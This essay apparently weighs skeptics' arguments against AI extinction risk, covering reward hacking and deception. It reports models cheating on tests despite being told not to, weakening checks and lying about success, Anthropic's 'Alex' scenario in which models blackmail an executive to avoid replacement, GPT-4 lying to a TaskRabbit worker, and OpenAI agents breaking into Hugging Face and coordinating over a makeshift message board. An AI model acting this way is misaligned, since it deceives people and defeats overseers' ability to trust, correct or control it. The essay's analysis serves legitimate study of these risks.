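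Developers train today's leading models on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains a great deal about what people value. They then adjust the models' behavior by rewarding some outputs over others, without typing in a final goal. This process is closer to Mitchell's picture of goals that develop through contact with human culture than to Bostrom's sand-counting AI, although the contact is through text rather than through a body or a childhood.

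But if people can't insert bad goals into a machine, they can't insert good ones either. This is a problem for the safety plan of LeCun, her debate partner in Toronto, which was to build objectives and constraints into the system. The outcome would also depend on the machine's upbringing.

### Fixed objectives and useful subgoals

Russell argues that any fixed objective we write down will probably omit something vital, because people care about thousands of things and can't list them all. For example, a system that scores plans only by how much carbon dioxide they remove gives no weight to human lives, so it will choose a plan that kills all eight billion people over one that spares them if the first removes slightly more. According to the Computing Community Consortium, Russell compared this problem in the 2021 debate to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn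 to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

He wants machines to learn human preferences rather than be given a longer list. Quanta Magazine describes one technique for this, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and infers what they want. Researchers have also taught robots to do backflips by showing people short clips of the attempts and asking which looked best. Mitchell doubts that such methods will extend to ideas like kindness or honesty. For instance, we want an AI assistant to be truthful, but not when the truth would violate someone's privacy or put them in danger.

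Russell and Mitchell agree more than their debate suggested, since both think it's a bad idea to write a fixed goal into a powerful machine. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports Russell's complaint that critics attack a straw man of alignment. If people write in a fixed goal anyway, Russell expects a disaster, while Mitchell expects that the machine would not be generally intelligent.

Bengio starts from self-preservation, the standard instrumental subgoal. Bostrom's general reasoning is that an agent with a goal some way in the future can often do more to achieve it if the agent is still around. The agent doesn't need to fear death or love life. Bostrom points out that people file their tax returns without any "drive" to do so, because filing averts trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. Bengio told The Hub that a system in this position might also need to please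 us or fool us.

This reasoning does not hold for every system. A system that cares only about finishing its current answer has little reason to preserve itself. One that does have reason to preserve itself might still let people switch it off if it cares enough about obeying them. Bostrom claims only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation.

Another subgoal on Bostrom's list creates a problem for Mitchell. An agent has a reason to stop others from changing its final goals, because it will do less to achieve its present goals if it no longer has them. There are exceptions, and Bostrom notes that people often let their values drift. But if a machine's values have to develop through an upbringing, that upbringing may have to succeed before the machine can resist it.

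Bengio also said that an AI might do things that it "doesn't realize" are really bad for us. Mitchell has a good answer, which is that a superintelligence presumably would realize this. To answer her, Bengio's side must argue that a machine could know we would object and still go ahead.

The AI safety researcher who listed how the Toronto debaters talked past each other described how a superintelligence could know what we value without caring, where "caring" means only that the knowledge changes what it does. He divided common sense into knowledge of facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and a sense of what one ought to do, such as not murdering a friend to take his belongings. A high-functioning sociopath knows that other people think murder is wrong and can predict exactly how they will react, but this knowledge doesn't restrain him.

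This is the best reply to Mitchell, and it implies a worse situation than the original paperclip story. People would probably notice early if a machine failed to understand them, but a machine that did understand them could foresee their objections and work around them.

Mitchell could answer that sociopaths are rare, and that in most people, understanding human values and caring about them develop together. That is true of people, but training an AI may not be enough like raising a child to have the same result.

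### Models that cheat when told not to

One piece of evidence on this question is a story in Mitchell's Quanta essay about a programmer who wanted his Roomba to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way its designer did not intend.

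The Roomba example doesn't count against Mitchell's view, because a vacuum cleaner has no common sense. But if understanding what people mean goes together with caring about it, systems that understand should mostly stop behaving like the Roomba.

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published figures on how often reward hacking occurred under different instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces them. The task appears to have been to write code that speeds up the training of AI models, and METR tried several additions to the prompt:

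| Addition to the prompt | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| An instruction to stick to methods the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| Stanford researchers will use the code to fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Rogero's table omits the number of runs. If the figures are exact, the second prompt had at least 20, since 95% is 19 out of 20. With only 20 runs per prompt, chance could easily move a figure by 15 points or more. The table is therefore poor evidence that any of these sentences changed the rate of cheating, but much better evidence that none of them came close to stopping it.

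A model doesn't need deep insight into human nature to understand what a user wants when the prompt says "Please do not cheat." Rogero also reports that models sometimes mention such an instruction in their written reasoning and then ignore it. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction by AI, so he has a side in this dispute. But he draws mostly on other groups' measurements and includes some that don't favor his side.

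*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* reports separate tests of five models in four scenarios. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often when told not to, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 cheated less than its predecessor, Claude 3.7. The exact ranking may be unreliable because the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also one of the five models tested. Still, all five could read the same instructions, so the large difference in cheating suggests that training affects how much models act on the instructions they read.

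In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research published an experiment that tested this more directly. As Rogero describes it, they trained o3 on assumptions about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded, then observed what it did when the two conflicted. The model strongly favored what the grader rewarded, and did so more as training went on. A lack of information about human wishes can't easily explain this, because the experimenters had supplied that information.

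Mitchell's defenders can also argue that some of the models that cheated may have misunderstood the user rather than disregarded them. In a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, models wrote out an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes, which he takes to suggest that they often see an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This explanation works less well for the OpenAI models whose written reasoning during training included the words "Let's hack."

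The behavior continued in 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. Cursor's figure is less damning, since a human programmer would normally be praised for looking up a published fix. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

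Comparing weaker and stronger models would be the most useful way to test Mitchell's argument. If caring came with common sense, the stronger ones should cheat less. Rogero finds the results mixed. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, found the same pattern except among Claude models. A third, SpecBench, was the only one to find that more capable models generally cheat less, as Mitchell's argument would lead us to expect. The comparison is imperfect because stronger models can find more ways to cheat and developers also train models not to.

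One group of results supports Mitchell's idea that traits come as a package. Anthropic found that when a model learned to reward hack, it also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, even though reward hacking is quite different from either. The company reduced the effect by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Nobody understands well why this works, but one possibility is that a model that breaks the rules learns to be a rule-breaker in general, while one that has permission does not. That looks more like character than an inserted goal. But the results also weaken Mitchell's conclusion, because they show that the traits that come together can be harmful.

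### From cheating on a test to killing people

None of this shows that a superintelligence would kill everyone. A model could give little weight to a test designer's wishes and still give great weight to human life, just as many students who cheat on exams would never hurt anyone. Current chatbots don't suggest exterminating humanity when asked how to reduce carbon dioxide. Mitchell was right that a superintelligence that couldn't see the problem with that plan is implausible.

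The high rates also come from tests that gave models an opportunity and an incentive to cheat. Cheating appears less common in ordinary use. The research group Transluce examined real sessions in which people used AI to write code, and Rogero reports that just under 2% contained flagrant or highly consequential cases of a model lying about its success or weakening the checks on its work.

So the surviving version of Mitchell's argument is that the concern for people a model picks up from human culture will be strong enough to restrain it even when it is far more capable than we are. That may turn out to be true, but Anthropic's experiment gives a specific reason for doubt. When the company used human feedback to train the bad behavior out of its reward-hacking model, the behavior disappeared from casual chats but persisted in more complex tasks, which are also the hardest for people to check.

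## Whether one AI could outcompete a civilization

An AI that cared nothing for people would still need enough power to defeat all of them. Complexity researchers doubt that being smarter than any human would give it that power, because most of what people can do depends on their shared culture and institutions. The AI would be up against a whole civilization, which is far more capable than any one person.

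### The argument from culture

The argument has four steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals because they build up knowledge, tools and institutions over many generations, and because they divide the work of using them.
2. No single brain, however good, could rebuild all of this by itself.
3. So a machine that is cleverer than any individual gains much less power from it than people imagine.
4. Such a machine would face the combined ability of a whole civilization, and would probably lose.

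The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected much of the evidence about human culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They ate a fern called nardoo, as the local people did, but didn't prepare it with all the steps that make it safe. Both men died, despite having ordinary human intelligence and a strong motive to use it. Henrich also cites experiments in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning by watching someone else.

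*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts. He did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy as a whole, so in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was.

Ted Chiang used the same idea in his New Yorker essay against the intelligence explosion. *Until Its Time Comes*, a response that accepts most of Chiang's essay, quotes his claim that this kind of self-improvement happens to human civilization, not to individuals. Scientists today, for example, have about the same brains as scientists in 1700 but can do more because they inherited better mathematics and instruments.

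All this is convincing as an account of people, but a language model doesn't start where Burke and Wills did. Developers train it on a large share of what people have written, which is why Farrell, Gopnik and their co-authors call such models a cultural technology. Today's chatbots could probably have told the two explorers how to prepare nardoo.

A lot of culture was never written down, though. Nobody learns to run a chip factory from published papers alone, and a machine would need years of practice or a lot of human help to acquire that kind of knowledge. So the argument from culture still has some force, but how much depends on what a machine can learn to do from written knowledge.

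### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras library for neural networks, made a similar case from outside the Santa Fe Institute in a November 2017 essay. On his website, the essay is titled "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), but gave its title as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion," which is a harder claim to defend.

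Chollet argued that a mind cannot get far without a suitable environment. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence, he wrote, and people with very high IQs do not take over the world. He accepted that billions of brains working over thousands of years may eventually build an AI smarter than a person. But he thought this AI could not build something greater than itself, just as no single person could.

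Yudkowsky replied that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person of the 20th century, had a brain of about the same size and speed as everyone else's, so his failure to take over the world is little evidence of what a brain a hundred times larger and a million times faster could do. Similarly, the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer that no human could reach the moon.

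His best example was AlphaGo Zero. Human players had built up knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, and no talented beginner could rediscover it alone. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and surpassed that knowledge. This refutes the general claim that no single system can redo what a civilization has done.

But Go is an unusually favorable case. Its rules are exact, and a program can play millions of games and get the result of each as soon as it ends. A machine redoing medical research would have to wait years for the results of each drug trial.

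Yudkowsky also cited a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, played against thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. Kasparov won, although his opponents together had thousands of times as much brain tissue. Human groups often combine their abilities badly, partly because speech is a slow way to pass information between brains. The game is fair evidence of that, but it says little about the importance of culture because Kasparov had studied other people's games since childhood.

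In an AI Podcast interview, François Chollet agreed that self-improvement is real and can speed up problem solving. He said it doesn't lead to an explosion because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky expected bottlenecks too. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fifty times because they would still have to wait for their experiments, but that would still be enormous. They disagreed about how much acceleration would remain after the bottlenecks, and in 2017 neither had measurements that could settle it.

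### A population of copies

In the argument from culture, one machine competes against a civilization. Yudkowsky objected that it hardly matters whether the rival is one agent or a hundred, as long as the whole behaves coherently. Bostrom's 2014 book had already described "collective superintelligence," a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the most direct reply in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022). He argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people if there were enough of them. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

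Training a model takes far more computing than running it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token. The computing used for one training run could therefore generate about 3D tokens (6ND ÷ 2N), whatever the size of the model.

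As an illustration, if D is 15 trillion, the training run used enough computing to write 45 trillion tokens. An AI worker writing 10 tokens a second around the clock would write about 315 million tokens a year, so the same computing could supply about 143,000 worker-years. If the training run took three months, the same chips could run about 570,000 workers for another three months.

This figure leaves out a lot. Chips usually do fewer useful operations per second when a model is writing than when it is training, and workers also need computing to read, both of which would reduce the number. Companies also keep many chips for running models all year round, which would increase it. The calculation counts words and doesn't measure how good the workers are.

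An estimate for a real company is much higher. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day, enough to write those 45 trillion in less than five days.

The average model wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research tasks. Chan and 21 co-authors, including Hinton, Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use this figure to estimate 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

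They assume that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, which may be too generous. The 500,000 tokens are what a model writes while attempting a day's work, and matching an expert might take far more. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) more modestly forecasts that each leading AI company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

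Even 200 million workers would be less than a tenth of the world's workforce. To outcompete everyone else, they would have to be faster, more skilled or better coordinated than people. Still, the argument from culture loses its most reassuring premise, that a single machine would be up against everyone.

### Whether copies share the same blind spots

A skeptic can reply that a million copies of one model are not much like a million people. Lu Hong and Scott Page expressed this idea mathematically in a 2004 paper, "Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers." Each solver in their model searches for better answers in its own way and stops when it cannot find one. They proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group beats a group of the best individuals, because the best solvers tend to resemble each other and so get stuck in the same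 places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the paper in 2014, pointing out that its theorem assumes that for every answer short of the best one, somebody in the population can improve it. A large enough random group then reaches the best answer almost by definition. The "best individuals" in the proof are in effect copies of a single solver, so they all get stuck in the same places. Thompson concluded that we can learn nothing about real teams of people from the theorem.

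The feature that makes the theorem a poor guide to human teams makes it more relevant to AI, because a company can deploy a million copies of its best model. But those copies need not behave identically. Their output is partly random, and a company can give each copy its own role, information or instructions.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) looked for variety within a single model. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and four ordinary language models. Another AI model counted signs of conversation in the written reasoning, such as answering one's own question or objecting to an earlier step. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer questions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, even after adjusting for the length of the reasoning.

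They also found a pattern of internal activity in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that accompanies exclamations like "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%. In a separate experiment, they trained small models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems, then rewarded them for correct answers. One model reached 40% accuracy after training on dialogues and about 18% after training on monologues.

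Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who worked on the study, take such results as evidence that good reasoning is social even inside one mind. A simpler explanation for the puzzle result is that a model that keeps exclaiming in surprise checks its work more often, and the checking did increase. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped much less, beating random patterns of other kinds by only about four percentage points. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the models simulate a group or one mind that simulates a conversation.

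On either explanation, one model can approach a problem in several ways, so it isn't as limited as the solvers in the theorem. But those approaches all come from the same training, so if one relies on a false belief, the others probably do too. Being alike may also help copies of a model work together, because human groups waste a lot of effort on rivalry and misunderstanding, and copies with the same goals would have less to argue about.

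### An intelligence explosion without a single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas start from the premise that intelligence is collective. They call the picture of one titanic mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong," but they still expect an intelligence explosion. They argue that each earlier explosion came from a new way of combining minds, such as language, writing or law. They expect the next to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

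They point out that an agent with a hard problem can already start copies of itself, give them parts of the task and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck could do the same. This is division of labor, one of the two things a lone machine lacks, according to the argument from culture.

Two of the institute's External Professors predict a world in which most minds are not human. That is closer to Karnofsky's picture than to the reassuring one. Unlike him, they expect people and AIs to work within shared institutions that keep each other in check. For example, an AI at a labor department might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. They compare this arrangement to the separation of powers in the US Constitution.

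It's a sensible proposal, but Evans and colleagues don't explain why humans would "remain in the loop", as they say, once agents did most of the work. People might lose influence gradually without any AI seizing power. Agents can also cooperate in ways their designers didn't intend. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board.

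They also warn that fear of a single runaway mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist." This is a good objection to policies that only make sense for one giant AI, but testing models before release and monitoring what they do would be just as useful against a trillion small AIs.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Even if Chiang is right that only collectives improve themselves, an intelligence explosion could still happen in a collective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive self-improvement can happen in a system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one round help produce the next. An AI company is such a system, and no single AI in it has to rewrite its own code.

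Such companies now automate much of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from pasting short snippets from chatbots to having agents write entire files. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% within several months of 2026. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes.

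The results of a test by METR were less impressive. METR used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and where 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR's estimate, which it calls very uncertain, is that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models started from a March 2026 record with up to $10,000 each to spend, which would have paid for about a 4% improvement at the human rate. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions.

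This was a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that several prominent researchers think agents only pick the low-hanging fruit. If so, agents would look very productive on a neglected project and much less productive on one that experts had spent years improving.

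Whether AI progress could accelerate itself depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Chan and colleagues model the quality of AI software, A, with the equation dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the amount of research labor, λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They then suppose that AI does all the research. Better software then provides proportionally more or better AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). As the software improves, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

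In historical data, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The same arithmetic implies infinitely many doublings in about 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down in the limit, but its most dramatic prediction comes only two months before the breakdown, so it deserves a good deal of suspicion. The inputs are uncertain too. Progress accelerates only if the ratio λ/β exceeds 1, and its 90% interval extends well below 1 in two of the three research areas behind the averages. The data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. On the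 other hand, the data leave out some kinds of software improvement, and including them would raise the ratio.

Chollet's bottlenecks reappear in the same paper. Experiments need computing power, training data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Computing power may be the most serious bottleneck. Nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

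Chollet also argued from the history of science, which he said had progressed at a steady, linear pace despite its feedback loops. But the US research workforce took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a fully automated one could grow that much in months or years. We can't infer from past progress how science would advance if its workforce grew that quickly.

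Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the most direct estimate of where things stand in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they wanted to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow even faster than in the past five years. In their models, the answer depends on the strengths of the links in a feedback loop, multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that a 10% improvement in AI leads to research that improves it by another 4%. The next round adds 1.6%, and the effect dies away. If the first 10% instead led to another 12%, each round would be bigger than the last.

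They roughly estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't reached that threshold and think newer systems are probably approaching it. As of late 2026, Chollet's prediction that bottlenecks would prevent an explosion has held, but this may be because AI still does too little of the research.

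A software explosion would also bypass one of the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues rely on, because better software can run in existing data centers. The resulting AIs would still depend on people for electricity and new chips. They might also be less capable than the word "explosion" suggests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow improvement at AI research from broad improvement at other valuable work. A loop that produced only narrow improvement could create millions of AIs that are brilliant at AI research but unable to keep a power station running.

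## Whether AI systems are agents or tools

Arguments about whether an AI would share our values, or could defeat a civilization, assume that it pursues goals. Mitchell, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans question that assumption. They think people imagine AI as a person with wishes, when a large language model is more like a library. If they are right, it makes little sense to worry that a model will turn on us.

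### Mitchell on metaphors

Mitchell wrote about whether AI systems are agents or tools in "The Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence," a November 2024 essay in *Science*. The National Education Policy Center reports in a commentary on the essay that she wants people to resist sloppy talk about AI and describe it as computation that simulates particular tasks. She returned to the subject in "Jagged Intelligence," published in *The Yale Review* in June 2026.

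There she suggests that the field's "original sin" was its name. In the 1950s, the computer scientist John McCarthy wanted to call it "artificial intelligence," while his cofounders Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing," which doesn't suggest a person. Chatbots add to the impression that AI systems are like people by writing fluently and calling themselves "I."

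Mitchell argues that the metaphors people use for AI change what they do. Scientists who think of a model as a mind find it natural to give it an IQ test. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, a defense that wouldn't work if AI were compared to a library. Lawmakers who imagine a "rogue" agent with a humanlike urge for power will want aggressive rules, such as limits on the computing power used in training. If they think of AI as a tool, they might regulate it like medical devices or cars.

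That last contrast is smaller than it sounds. In the United States, makers of the riskiest medical devices need a regulator's approval before selling them. In Toronto, Tegmark asked for much the same for AI.

Mitchell also argues that the metaphor is inaccurate, which its bad effects alone would not show. She says a language model has no body, no concept of self, and no "self-generated desires or motivations." People are curious and care what happens to them, whereas a model learns passively from text that others wrote.

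AI systems may lack self-generated goals, but a goal that comes from training or from a user's instructions can still guide what a system does.

Every comparison carries some risk of this kind. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists dozens, including a brain, an alien, a god, a trick and a bureaucracy. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) objects to articles that claim AI will certainly cause some result because it is just like something else. The objection applies both to people who compare AI to an invading species and to those who compare it to a card catalog.

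### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed alternative. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, let people use what others have learned. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, help large numbers of people coordinate. Farrell and colleagues think large models do both.

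Their best example is a price. A baker doesn't need to know that a drought has ruined the wheat harvest, because the higher price of flour is enough to make her use less of it. The price is useful because it leaves out nearly everything about the harvest. Election results and government statistics also compress a lot of information into something simple.

A language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing. Farrell and colleagues borrow Ted Chiang's comparison with a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Shalizi (2025) writes on his website that these models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval."

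The comparison leads to several predictions, none of which mention a takeover:

- Models will be most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, which may make culture more uniform. People could counteract this by having varied models debate one another.
- Power will shift toward those who can make full use of AI, and away from the people it is used on and those who supply its data.
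- Writers and other producers of information will fight with the companies that distribute it, as they did over earlier media. The fight will be worse this time because so few companies own the models.
- Officials will pay more attention to whatever AI makes easy to measure. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and largely ignored the housing market.

Farrell and colleagues point out that people built institutions to temper earlier technologies, including libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission for markets. These took sustained effort and continual revision. The obvious counterparts for AI would be rules about who gets paid for training data and who is liable for a model's mistakes, but Farrell and colleagues don't draft any.

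The researchers who see AI as a tool still think it could matter as much as print did. The related idea that AI is a "normal technology," associated with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mainly about speed. Mitchell summarizes it as the view that AI will transform society over time instead of all at once.

I'd expect most people who worry about extinction to accept nearly all of these predictions.

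 The dispute is over whether the comparison also rules out systems that act on their own.

Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their ideas about it, and design new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this one day, but argue that large models "simply sample and generate text and images" and that making them bigger won't change that. They overlook that a model can send emails and run programs by generating text, if a developer connects it to a computer that carries out the text as commands.

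Some of their comparisons also suggest that a system can be dangerous without having wishes of its own. A library is passive, but a bureaucracy can pursue a target that everyone working in it thinks is foolish, and a market can build toward a crash that no trader wants.

In *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), Farrell and Shalizi again call it a category error to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making." In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (Digital Humanities Now, August 2025), Farrell had remarked that even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was toning down his talk of artificial general intelligence. That evidence is now weaker, because about a year later Altman was among the executives calling for slower development of powerful AI, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans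 losing control*.

### Why chatbots lie

In *人工智能聊天机器人为何会撒谎*, the Chinese edition of her Science column "Why AI Chatbots Lie to Us," Mitchell (2025) tries to explain why models sometimes behave as if they have wishes, even if they have none. She begins with a colleague who asked Anthropic's Claude to collect data from a website and received a perfectly formatted file of data that Claude had made up.

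Mitchell's most dramatic example is a test in which Anthropic's staff told models to play "Alex," a fictional company's AI whose goal was to advance American industrial competitiveness. The company's emails revealed that its chief executive planned to replace Alex with a system that had a more global outlook, and that he was having an affair. By her account, the models threatened the executive in nearly all the tests. One warned him in veiled terms that it had information that could do him serious personal harm.

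Mitchell thinks the models' training explains the blackmail better than a fear of being shut down. Models learn from a vast amount of human writing to continue in whatever role the prompt sets up, which is why Anthropic advises users to tell Claude that it is, say, the chief financial officer of a software company. Stories about AI that attacks people to save itself are among the most common plots in science fiction, and the emails gave the models enough cues to follow that plot. Anthropic acknowledged that putting so much relevant information in the prompt may have made blackmail more likely, much as a gun on stage in the first act leads an audience to expect a shot.

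Human raters prefer answers that are polite, helpful and agreeable, so training on their ratings teaches models to flatter people, and perhaps to fake a result instead of admitting failure. This seems to explain the invented data well.

Role-playing is a plausible explanation of the blackmail too, and it can be tested by checking whether models misbehave less when the scenario contains fewer cues. But it isn't very reassuring, because a model that plays a rogue AI while connected to a real email account still sends the executive a real threat.

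Mitchell seems to agree. She warned that the trend toward autonomous AI might bring out more misbehavior, and she sided with researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. That's a stricter policy than many people who fear extinction ask for. Her view of what models are differs greatly from theirs, but she doesn't trust the models any more than they do.

### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

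Mitchell also looked into the most famous story of an AI deceiving someone. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Cox covered the story for Vice, and 80 Level concluded that GPT-4 could trick people to get what it wants.

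Mitchell found that people had done much of the work. Thinking A.I.des' *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blog post that draws on her analysis, describes the help as "massive human support." The evaluators, then part of the Alignment Research Center and now called METR, later published a fuller record in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, which makes it possible to check who did what:

| Step | Who supplied it |
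|---|---|
| The plan to hire a person | The evaluators, in the prompt |
| A TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 | The evaluators |
| Clicking and typing on the website | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| The job description and an offer of $20 | GPT-4 |
| Asking the same worker to solve more CAPTCHAs | A researcher, who overwrote GPT-4's own idea |
| Hiding that it was a robot, and the excuse | GPT-4 |

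The worker's original job was only to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and the worker did so without asking awkward questions. GPT-4 then encountered another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It proposed giving this one to another copy of itself, which would have been useless, so the researcher replaced that sentence with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker asked the question during this second stage. GPT-4 never logged in, because the last CAPTCHA expired while it was leaving the worker a five-star review and a 10% tip.

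Thinking A.I.des' *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* argues that a fair researcher would have stopped before giving the hint. But ARC Evals say they were exploring abilities just beyond those of current models, and helping a model past a small obstacle is a reasonable way to do that. The short public version was more at fault, because it made GPT-4 look far more independent than it was.

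Mitchell was right that humans helped GPT-4, but nobody told it to lie. The hint contained nothing about deception, and GPT-4 wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," before answering the worker. The false name in the prompt, Mary Brown, may have encouraged the lie by setting GPT-4 up to pose as a person. This was a single run, so it shows that GPT-4 could tell a useful lie, but not how often it would.

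Crooked Timber's *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023) argues for an extreme version of the skeptical reading, in which GPT-4 generated half of a story about an AI that fools a worker but never tried to fool anybody itself. The worker unknowingly supplied some of the dialogue. The essay acknowledges that an AI that perfectly mimicked a takeover of the world until the end would have taken over the world, but argues that the mimicry is unlikely to extend that far. That may be right, but it turns a philosophical question into a practical one about how long such a system can keep going without help.

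### Goals without wishes

*AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes a program that did a lot of damage without a mind. In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time.

But the worm couldn't change its approach when people worked out how to stop it. The extinction argument depends on whether a system keeps steering toward the same outcome when something gets in its way. A thermostat does this a little. If you open a window, it turns up the heating, but if you cut its wire, it has no other way to warm the room. A chess program can overcome a huge variety of defenses, but only in chess. On this functional definition, agency comes in degrees, and an experimenter can measure it by adding obstacles and watching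 what happens, without settling whether the system feels anything.

Tegmark used the word this way when he told The Hub that a rogue AI would have a goal that it "relentlessly optimizes."

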